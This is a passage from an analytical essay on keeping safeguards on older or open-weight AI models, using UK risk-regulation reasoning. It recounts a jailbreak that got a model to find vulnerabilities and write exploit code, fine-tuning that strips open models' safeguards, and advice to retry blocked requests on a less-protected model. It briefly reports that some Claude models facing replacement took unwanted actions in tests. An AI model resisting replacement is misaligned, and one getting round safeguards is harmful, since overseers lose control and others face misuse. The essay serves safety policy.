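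A customer who pins a model version has good grounds to expect the same answers from month to month, but much weaker grounds to expect the same safeguards, because adding a classifier leaves most answers unchanged. A developer can therefore keep the weights fixed and still add blocking and account checks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model after release.

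New safeguards are harder to add to fine-tuned versions. A customer that has trained GPT-4o further on its own data runs a separate set of weights, so new weights for the base model don't improve the customer's version. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers can't start new training jobs. Existing versions will keep running until OpenAI withdraws the base model, and until then only a safeguard outside the weights can protect them.

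### Routing risky requests

A developer that doesn't want to replace a whole version can reroute only its most sensitive conversations to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) set out a plan to send conversations in which its system detected signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed its safety rules more consistently.

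By late September OpenAI was testing the routing system, and users of GPT-4o were complaining. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that routing applied to one message at a time, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On 3 October OpenAI began sending rerouted conversations from non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had trained to handle distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. This better protected people who had chosen GPT-4o, without any change to GPT-4o itself. A safeguard in a new model can therefore also protect people who chose an older one.

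Routing depends on recognising the right messages, which are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector caught all of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would flag 100 correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. If ChatGPT refused to answer every flagged message, the system would be unusable. Sending them to another capable model is tolerable, although users who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner noticed the switch. Missing a message is more serious, because the old version then answers it with its old safeguards.

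OpenAI announced this routing for ChatGPT. A company that pins a model version through the API does so to get that version's answers, so silently substituting another model would defeat the purpose. The developer would instead have to refuse the request or tell the customer's software that another model had answered.

### Restricting who may use a version

A developer can also keep a risky version available only to people it trusts. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity. The same approach would work for an old version that some customers still need.

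A developer can restrict a model to certain users only as well as it can identify them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who reach a model through another company's app are harder to identify than paying customers. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer decides against keeping a model open to approved customers because attackers could take over those customers' accounts.

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so the partial restriction became a total one.

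### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The order, an export control directive with immediate effect, arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

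Anthropic complied but objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

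If those tests are right, the suspension removed very little risk, because anyone who wanted that help could get it from a model that was still available. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The letter gave no reasons, so it isn't clear whether the government was worried about those particular vulnerabilities or about what else the method might unlock.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after about 18 days. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

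The main change announced to the model's safeguards was a new classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's figures, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When the system blocks a request to Fable 5, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

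A legal order forced this suspension, so it is little help in predicting when a developer would withdraw a model voluntarily, but it is more useful for estimating how long a retrofit takes. Under pressure, Anthropic trained a classifier for a released model and put it into service within 18 days, without waiting for a successor. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on such safeguards before launch, and a developer with fewer specialists might need longer. Even so, a developer that took two or three months would need to explain the delay.

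Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. When a model's retirement is planned, the lag between Anthropic's own services and these clouds can last many months.

O'Brien and colleagues predicted that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to depend on them. Their examples of easy withdrawals were Microsoft's Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, which lasted three days. Fable 5 was also only three days old when Anthropic suspended it, so few customers can have had time to build it into their products. Customers have had longer to build products that depend on an old version.

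### Bringing retirement forward

Customers can plan for an early retirement better than for a sudden suspension. OpenAI's policy is to give API customers at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI makes an exception to all these periods for "safety or compliance concerns". A developer with such an exception can't tell a regulator that its notice period prevents it from withdrawing a dangerous version.

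Users can make it difficult to retire a model early. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. VentureBeat reports that the reaction was unusually strong. People organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, some because they relied on the model for work and others because they were emotionally attached to it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised substantial notice before removing it again.

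Users told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, which partly overlapped with what worried safety researchers. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and argued that its training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. OpenAI could hardly remove the hazard without also removing something users wanted. For the next few months, it kept the model and routed the most sensitive conversations away from it.

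On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users on the service, that could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI expected some of them to be frustrated. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) linked the company's careful tone to the protests of the previous August.

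OpenAI didn't cite safety as a reason for withdrawing GPT-4o, and the withdrawal was incomplete. Business, enterprise and education customers kept the model inside their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Dated versions stayed in the API with a retirement date in January 2027. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets an organisation keep some older models for a limited transition when models change in future. If a developer retires a version for safety reasons, it has to end these kinds of access too, or at least add the missing safeguard to them.

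Retirement is also reversible. Anthropic promises in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and says it is exploring ways to offer some of them again after retirement. Stored weights pose no misuse risk to the public while nobody can use them. But a model that is brought back should meet the standards in force at that time, including every safeguard the developer deferred because it was about to retire the model.

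Anthropic also describes a drawback of retiring models that has no equivalent in a chemical plant. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took actions their developer would not want. This gives developers a reason to be careful about how they train models to respond to retirement, but it only weakly supports leaving a poorly protected version in service.

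### Whose losses count

Most of the losses from an early retirement fall on customers, and HSE excludes these from the calculation. In an invented example, withdrawing an old version six months early costs the developer £50,000, and 10,000 business customers each spend £2,000 on testing a replacement. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must withdraw the version under HSE's method if doing so prevents at least £5,000 of harm. If the customers' £20 million counted too, the threshold would be about £2 million. Whether customers' losses are excluded therefore matters far more here than the choice of disproportion factor.

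Retiring a model may even save the developer money overall. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, and most of the retired model's customers will probably move to another model from the same company. If HSE's rules are read literally, a developer would then have to retire each old version as soon as a safer one was ready.

Excluding customers' losses is reasonable because customers chose the service and profit from it, while the people misuse would harm had no say. A developer could also claim almost any figure for these losses, and nobody could check it. Some of them count anyway, because the developer loses money when a customer cancels a contract or wins a refund. Any danger that withdrawal creates, such as to a hospital's patients, still counts as a risk.

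Where the essence of a business depends on a particular design, HSE also accepts that it can't reject the design and so stop the business, although it expects such cases to be rare. Every major provider already retires its API versions on a schedule, so a developer could claim at most that customers need reasonable notice, not that unchanging versions are the essence of an API.

For a service that many others build on, the exclusion works well for a classifier or an account check, which has little effect on most customers. It works badly for a withdrawal, because it ignores £20 million of other people's work. A sensible adaptation would let customers' losses influence which measure the developer chooses and how much notice it gives, as long as the risk stays tolerable in the meantime, but would not let those losses justify doing nothing. If a developer wants to keep an old version because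 moving would harm its customers, that is also a good reason to add the classifier, which would spare them the move.

### Whether the replacement is safer

Replacing an old version reduces risk only if its successor is safer in use, and newer models are usually more capable as well as better guarded. Write u for an attacker's chance of success with an unguarded model and q for the share of attempts that its safeguards fail to stop. The successor is the safer of the two against misuse only if

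u(new) × q(new) < u(old) × q(old).

In the earlier example, safeguards cut an attacker's chance of success from 40% to 2% with the new model and from 10% to 5% with the old one. The new model loses its advantage if its safeguards fail more than 12.5% of the time. If someone discovered a jailbreak that worked on a quarter of attempts, the attacker's chance would rise to 10%, twice the chance with the old model. The new model could also make a successful attack more destructive, which this comparison leaves out.

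This is a strong argument for care in releasing a more capable model, but a weak reason to keep the old version. Once both are available, an attacker can use whichever works better. Retiring the old one only removes an option, so it can't help an attacker who already has access to the new one. The exception is a successor that the developer offers only to approved users, because opening it to everyone in order to retire the old version could increase the risk.

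Many ordinary users, by contrast, use whatever model the developer gives them. If a company's automated assistant follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, it may do more damage when it runs on a more capable model. The developer has to test for this before moving these customers to a new version.

A newer model isn't automatically an improvement, but OpenAI's figures on distress show a large improvement from GPT-4o to the October 2025 version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the two models' answers in difficult conversations found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers on psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42% fewer on emotional reliance, and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide. However, OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and any two clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of judgements.

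The August version of GPT-5 did much worse than the October version on OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental-health conversations, meeting the company's standard 27% of the time compared with 92%. On emotional reliance, the scores were 50% and 97%. OpenAI chose test cases that models tended to fail, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. The announcement gives no scores for GPT-4o on these tests, so it's unclear whether people who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August were safer at first. By October they probably were, because of further training rather than because the model was a generation newer.

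Whether a newer or older model is the safer destination also depends on the danger. OpenAI sent people in distress to a newer model because it responded better, while Anthropic sends blocked cybersecurity requests to an older one because it is less capable. The older model therefore receives requests that a stricter system flagged as suspicious. Its safeguards still matter, because Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A developer that uses an old version as a fallback has less reason than other developers to defer new safeguards for it.

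## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

In the running example, the developer runs all three old versions on servers it controls. Suppose it also published the weights of a smaller model a year ago, and thousands of people have downloaded them. The developer can't add its new classifier to those copies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams leave open models out of their scheme of deployment corrections for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models.

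### How copies spread

Most people get open weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Each download is a complete working copy that its owner can run, change or post elsewhere without the developer's involvement. The *International AI Safety Report* warned in 2025 that after publication there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

Many of the copies in circulation have been compressed, or quantised, which means that each weight is stored with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Specialist groups do this for other developers' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Three groups that mainly repackage models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Quantised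 models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. One compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded models posted in the final year of the data. People who use these versions may never visit the original developer's page.

Other copies are fine-tuned derivatives, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees, one of which links one IBM model to 146 derivatives. All of these derivatives can inherit a weakness in the original, and a later fix to the original won't correct it in a derivative unless its maker starts again from the corrected weights.

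Deleting the original download of an open-weight model has little effect on the copies. In August 2024, Runway took down its download of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and other people reposted it. Longpre and colleagues counted two of the reposted copies among the ten most downloaded models posted over the following year.

### How long old models stay in use

No developer knows how many copies of its open model are running. Download counts are the main public evidence, and they can overstate or understate the number.

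*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and by 23 May 2026 its 8-billion-parameter chat version had 152 million downloads, more than any other model of about its size. Two models from 2023, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 2 7B, had 59 million and 31 million. These are lifetime totals, so many of the downloads could be old. But the total for the whole Llama family rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, although Meta had released few models in the previous year. Nearly a third of all Llama downloads since late 2023 came in those six months.

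Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests, so their download figures can overstate use. Longpre and colleagues found this problem most serious for models from before 2023. One widely used program, for example, repeatedly downloaded a small, old Meta model just to test itself. They therefore count a download in their main rankings only if it comes within a year of the model's creation. Download figures can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and runs it for three years counts as a single download.

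Making a derivative usually takes deliberate effort, so it is better evidence of interest. Llama's share of new derivatives fell steeply, from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, but it was still well above zero.

Request logs are closer still to actual use. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, their company's service for reaching open models on other companies' servers. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received 32% of the requests in the published sample, more than the newer V3.2. Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, was still in use despite several later Qwen releases. Li and colleagues suggest that customers keep a version they have already tested and tuned their prompts for, which is also why customers of hosted models pin a snapshot. The sample covers one service in one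 quarter, so it can't show how quickly use of a model declines.

Some evidence also points to fast decline. On OpenRouter, a similar service, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, according to Lambert and Brand. They had data only for each month's ten busiest models, so some Llama traffic may have continued. On the other hand, The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a secondhand summary, reports that as of August, no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded.

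Ordinary use of an open model can apparently collapse within a year or continue for more than two. Misuse depends much less on popularity, because someone who wants an old model for its weak safeguards needs only one of the millions of working copies.

### Why remaining life no longer helps

ONR's allowance for plant near closure requires an irrevocably fixed end date, and an open-weight model has no end date. The developer can stop supporting the model, but every copy will still run. A deferral also requires the developer to be able to monitor those copies and stop them if the risk becomes intolerable, and it can do neither.

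The earlier calculation for declining use can show how much this matters. If use halves every h months and never stops altogether, all future use adds up to

h / ln 2

months at today's level. With h at two months the total is about 3 months, and with h at two years it is about 35. At the hosted example's ceiling of £13,300 for each month of protection, 35 months would justify spending about £460,000.

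If misuse doesn't decline, the undiscounted total has no limit. At HSE's maximum discount rate of 1.5% a year, a constant risk is worth about 67 times its annual value, which would raise the ceiling to about £10.7 million. A language model is unlikely to be misused at a constant rate for generations, but a developer can't reduce these figures by citing a retirement date.

The figures are for a safeguard that reaches every copy of the model, which no safeguard does after the weights are published. ALARP doesn't require impossible measures. ONR expects duty-holders to assess risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their "control or influence", including risks from outside their operations if they can do something about them. A copy on a stranger's computer is beyond the developer's control and mostly beyond its influence, so the developer must do far less for its open model than for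 the three hosted ones.

On its own, that would reward a developer for giving up control, since it could escape the duty to retrofit the weights by publishing them. But until publication, the developer had complete control of the model and could foresee that people would misuse copies. ONR expects operators of long projects to assess risk over the whole period and to protect future generations as well as the present one. By analogy, before publishing, the developer has to consider all the harm the copies might contribute to for as long as anyone runs them.

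Before release, an open-weight model is also comparable to a new nuclear facility, for which good practice is only a starting point. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally expects a new facility to stay below the upper limit of tolerable risk and, where reasonably practicable, to meet a stricter target at which the risk is broadly acceptable. The developer can't claim a retrofit cost, because it hasn't released the model yet. If a better safeguard becomes available a month before the planned release, delaying the release to add it will often be easier to justify than releasing the model without it.

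ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. It also prefers engineered safeguards to rules that people have to follow. For an open model, this ranking puts keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights above training the model to refuse, and puts licence terms last.

### What a developer can still do after release

The developer of the year-old open model keeps some influence. It can replace the official download, publish a notice, change the licence, ask hosting companies to add filters, and release a safer successor.

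Replacing the official download protects people who haven't yet downloaded the model, and may also reach software that downloads the files again each time it runs. It doesn't change existing copies, compressed versions on other pages or models derived from the original. The replacement could therefore affect much of the model's future innocent use but very little deliberate misuse, because anyone who prefers the old file can find it.

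A notice warns people who want to use the model safely, such as a hospital whose software depends on it. They may be easier to find than the number of copies suggests. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, so the developer could write directly to the people who maintain the most popular derivatives. But a notice does not stop misusers, who could learn from a detailed one which version to look for.

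Licence terms have limited reach. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of the most popular models of all kinds, licences with an acceptable-use policy covered 9.7% of downloads in 2025, while models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2%. Only about 3.6% of downloads were of models that required users to accept conditions or share information first. New terms would normally apply only to new downloads. A licence gives the developer some leverage over an identifiable company with a reputation to protect, but hardly any over someone who misuses the model anonymously.

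Hosting companies can do much more, because they run the model on their own servers and can filter its inputs and outputs. The developer could give them its classifier, but there are many hosts. Li and colleagues observed 29 providers, of which 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1, and note that providers differ in the safety measures they add. If 20 of those 23 used the classifier, their customers would be better protected, but a determined misuser could switch to one of the other three. Filters at hosts could cover a large share of casual misuse, but none of the misuse on private machines.

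A safer successor draws ordinary users away from the old model over time, and it is the only one of these measures that can include better-filtered training data. But existing copies of the old model remain as dangerous as they were, and the successor brings risks of its own. When an operator builds several reactors to one design, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation lets it reuse the earlier safety arguments if the overall risk is low, but expects it to take account of what it has learned since. A developer of a series of open models should likewise update its safety argument before releasing each new model.

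Suppose these measures together could prevent a tenth of the remaining risk. The ceiling of £460,000 would then fall to £46,000. That would still pay for a notice, a replacement file and some weeks of work with hosting companies, so the developer can't dismiss the measures as pointless. The developer could have prevented the other nine-tenths of the risk only before release.

### Filtering the training data

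A safeguard for an open-weight model has to keep working after other people have changed the weights. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is the most promising method so far, because further training can't uncover knowledge the model never acquired.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. (This is a different O'Brien from the one who wrote about deployment corrections.) They filtered the data to keep the models from learning certain biology that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

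Their full filter has two stages, much like the lightweight classifiers for hosted models. A keyword list screens every document, and about 92% pass. A small language classifier then screens the rest, so that an ordinary biology paper isn't removed just for mentioning a pathogen. The team also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed everything the keywords flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

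Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips and used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The share should be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. Even at 1%, filtering for a $300 million training run would cost $3 million. A developer would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate if the unfiltered model might help someone make a weapon and no one could recall it.

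The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge, so the many people who make derivatives without wanting to weaken a model's safeguards are unlikely to weaken this one by accident.

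O'Brien, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone equipped to run a hundred could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since even the harmless stand-in material and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce. How much that would hold back a well-funded group is unknown.

The models could also use the missing information when the team supplied it in the prompt. An assistant with a search tool might therefore find what the filter removed, although a person with the same tool could read it directly. It helped to add a second safeguard that disrupts how the model processes such material, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack in the study.

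Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any part of the data. A developer could therefore use filtering to limit weapons knowledge but would need another safeguard to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

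These results all come from small models answering test questions, and the team deliberately made the models no more capable than the experiment required. Several frontier developers have said they filter their pretraining data, but as of August 2025 none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. So outsiders can't yet tell whether these results hold for frontier models.

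### Training that resists tampering

Other researchers have tried to make refusals themselves harder to remove by changing how a developer trains the model after pretraining. Such a method would be more convenient, since the developer could apply it to a finished model shortly before release.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for such defences, because earlier claims were hard to compare. Designers had often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, while outside testers found that the best held for only several hundred. The team tested 21 open models, five of which had special defences. They counted an attempt to weaken a model's safeguards only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a model that has forgotten most of what it knew is of little use to someone who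 wants to misuse it.

After tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on a scale where 0 means no harmful help and 1 means detailed, convincing help. The best defence lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because the model stopped answering in the required format.

The team then applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood full-strength tampering. Some, when carefully tuned, worked against much weaker attempts. One reduced the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, so these methods may still stop people with little time or data.

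Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, although early tests on two larger ones gave similar results. TamperBench did not test filtered training data, so it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

A developer could reasonably leave out a defence that removes more than half of a model's measured ability and barely improves the worst case. Leaving out data filtering would be much harder to justify, because filtering is cheap and did no measurable damage to the model's performance in other subjects. If the risk is still intolerable with filtering, the remaining option is to keep the weights private and offer the model only as a hosted service. This would sacrifice some benefits of open models, which help independent research and make AI less dependent on a few companies. Most of that loss would fall on people other than the developer. HSE's rules exclude such losses, but even counting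 them couldn't make an intolerable risk acceptable.

### Releasing in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model's risks can offer the model through an API first and publish the weights later, after seeing how people use it. Publishing the weights is irreversible, but until then the developer can still correct or withdraw the model.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI released the weights in August. The delay came at the right point, when OpenAI could still change the model or decide not to release it, but the delay alone doesn't show that the tests led to any change.

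The public couldn't use the model during this delay, so it was not a staged release. OpenAI could learn from its own testers but not from real misuse. By 23 May 2026, the two gpt-oss models had been downloaded 106 million times, according to Lambert and Brand. OpenAI can't add any safeguard it has developed since then to those copies.

Mistral's API preview of Mistral Large 4, offered before the weights, is closer to a staged release. Whether such a preview improves safety depends on how the developer uses it. A company can also use a preview to attract customers or find ordinary bugs, and if it has already promised the weights by a certain date, it may discover a danger too late to act.

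For a preview to be useful, the developer would have to set release criteria in advance and be willing to keep the weights private if the model failed them. A classifier that stops nearly every attack during the preview isn't part of the weights, so a good record on the API could make the open model look much safer than it is. The developer therefore also has to test the weights without the classifier, and after the kinds of modification it expects other people to make.

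Staging also can't reveal what people will learn to do with the model years later. It works best against faults that appear quickly, such as an unexpected ability or a common form of misuse. For dangers that emerge more slowly, the developer has to leave a margin of safety at release, because it won't be able to correct its estimate of the risk afterward.

### If an open model can do the same

Open models are also an argument against retrofitting hosted ones. If someone can get the same dangerous help from a model that nobody controls, adding a classifier to an old hosted version may only make them switch to that model.

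The timing strengthens this argument. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which is roughly the interval between Claude Sonnet versions. If a version is at the frontier when it launches, open models catch up with it at about the time its successor appears. For the remaining nine months or so, when the developer would be deciding whether to retrofit the older version, anyone who wants to misuse it has a comparable open alternative.

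Write s for the share of the harm that would happen anyway because misusers would switch to an open model. The real benefit of the retrofit is then

(1 − s) × B.

If s is 90%, the £80,000 ceiling for the old hosted version falls to £8,000, which might not even pay for connecting and testing a classifier. Anthropic made a similar argument about the suspension of Fable 5. One of the alternatives it named was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, which is known for its open models.

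One difficulty is that every developer could make this argument. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that protecting its own would achieve nothing while the other four remain available, and if all five rely on that claim, none of them acts. ALARP avoids this because it applies to the risk from each duty-holder's own activity. ONR expects neighbouring nuclear sites to justify their own risks separately, and it would be odd to let one skip a safeguard because the other was just as dangerous. A developer might fairly use s to decide which of its models to protect first, but the case for using s to protect none of them is much weaker.

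The value of s also depends on who the misuser is. A hosted app needs no setup or technical skill and is often free. Running a large open model privately takes expensive hardware and some expertise, and few people do it. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Longpre and colleagues put the median size of downloaded models in 2025 at only 406 million parameters. The open models people usually download are therefore not the ones that trail the frontier by four months.

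One weakness of this reply is that a misuser can also pay a hosting company to run the large model. With 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1, hardware is not much of a barrier. Lack of skill is still a barrier if the model has been trained to refuse and the misuser would have to modify it. The value of s may be close to 1 for an expert group, but it may be much lower for impulsive or inexperienced people, who are the ones a classifier on a consumer app is most likely to stop.

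Four months is also an average across many abilities. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch AI report, from 2024, that found lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark. A developer that wants to rely on an open alternative has to show that the open model is comparable at the dangerous task in question, as Anthropic tried to do in the Fable 5 case. This may become harder if open developers adopt data filtering, since an open model could then match a hosted one in programming and general knowledge but be far weaker on pathogens.

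The argument doesn't apply to people who aren't looking for a way round the safeguards. If an old hosted version responds badly to someone in a mental-health crisis, or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, an open model elsewhere doesn't reduce the harm. For those dangers s is close to zero, and the developer has to assess the retrofit as if no open model existed.

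## What developers have done with older models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together but applied its new safeguards against weapons misuse only to Opus 4. Sonnet 4 stayed in service for 13 months, while Anthropic applied the same safeguards to the more capable models that followed. This is the most useful case for judging deferral because Anthropic published its reason for leaving Sonnet 4 out.

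### Why Anthropic protected Opus 4 and not Sonnet 4

The safeguards belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection in Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. At the tier below, ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and gives people a way to report vulnerabilities. ASL-3 adds tighter security for the model's weights, a bug bounty, review of past conversations, and classifiers that check inputs and outputs as the model runs. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

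Anthropic requires ASL-3 safeguards for a model once it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic also applied these safeguards to any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to introduce the safeguards early, on its "next, most advanced model", even if they turned out to be unnecessary. It did so partly to have them ready and partly to start learning from real use. Anthropic did not add them to Sonnet 3.7, which it considered well below the threshold.

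Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but had not established that it had, and kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly and "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", so Anthropic released it under ASL-2, like Sonnet 3.7.

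This argument addresses only the benefit B in the ALARP comparison, not the cost C. Anthropic didn't claim that the ASL-3 classifiers would be too expensive or too hard to install on Sonnet 4, and it would have had trouble supporting either claim. It expected them to require only a "moderate" amount of extra computing, and it had already run them on an older model, Sonnet 3.7. Outside testers attacked that setup in a bug bounty before the launch. Ordinary customers never got it, but the test shows that the retrofit was technically possible.

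### How long Sonnet 4 went without the classifiers

Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to the Sonnet line with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, described Sonnet 4 as still widely used and as Anthropic's most capable model with only ASL-2 protections. Any more capable Claude model must therefore have had ASL-3 protections by then, including Opus 4.6, the strongest at the time. By Anthropic's own account, Sonnet 4 ran without those protections for its first nine months.

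The evidence for the last four months is indirect. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for Claude app users, offers Sonnet 4 as an alternative with "different safety measures". The page was still online two days before Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 in June 2026. This suggests that Sonnet 4 probably never received the ASL-3 classifiers, but companies often forget to update help pages, so the page may have been out of date.

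Sonnet 4 had classifiers of some kind. According to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, from the Claude 4 models onwards, classifiers can stop a response partway through if it seems to break the company's policies. But Sonnet 4 lacked the stronger classifiers that Anthropic had built specifically to stop weapons misuse and had tested for months by attacking them.

Even on the protected models, the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed this in its next risk report, of August 2026. The gap had nothing to do with a model's age. But a developer that lists a model as protected still has to check every route by which people reach it, including when it adds the safeguards after release.

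### Sending blocked requests to the less protected model

Anthropic also directed customers from the protected model to the unprotected one. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises developers whose requests Sonnet 4.5 has blocked to use Sonnet 4, or to write software that retries there automatically. Anthropic did so because the filters sometimes mistook harmless encoded text, such as the identifiers that programming tools assign to code changes, for an attempt to hide something. Most customers who followed the advice were presumably doing ordinary work.

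Someone looking for help with a weapon could follow the same advice, so it was safe only if Sonnet 4 was much less useful for that purpose. The earlier comparison of an attacker's chances gives a rough idea of how much less. If the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, as in Anthropic's first tests, and u is again the attacker's chance with an unguarded model, Sonnet 4 would be the worse choice for the attacker only if

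u(Sonnet 4) < (4.4 / 86) × u(Sonnet 4.5).

Sonnet 4 would have to be less than about a twentieth as useful as its successor.

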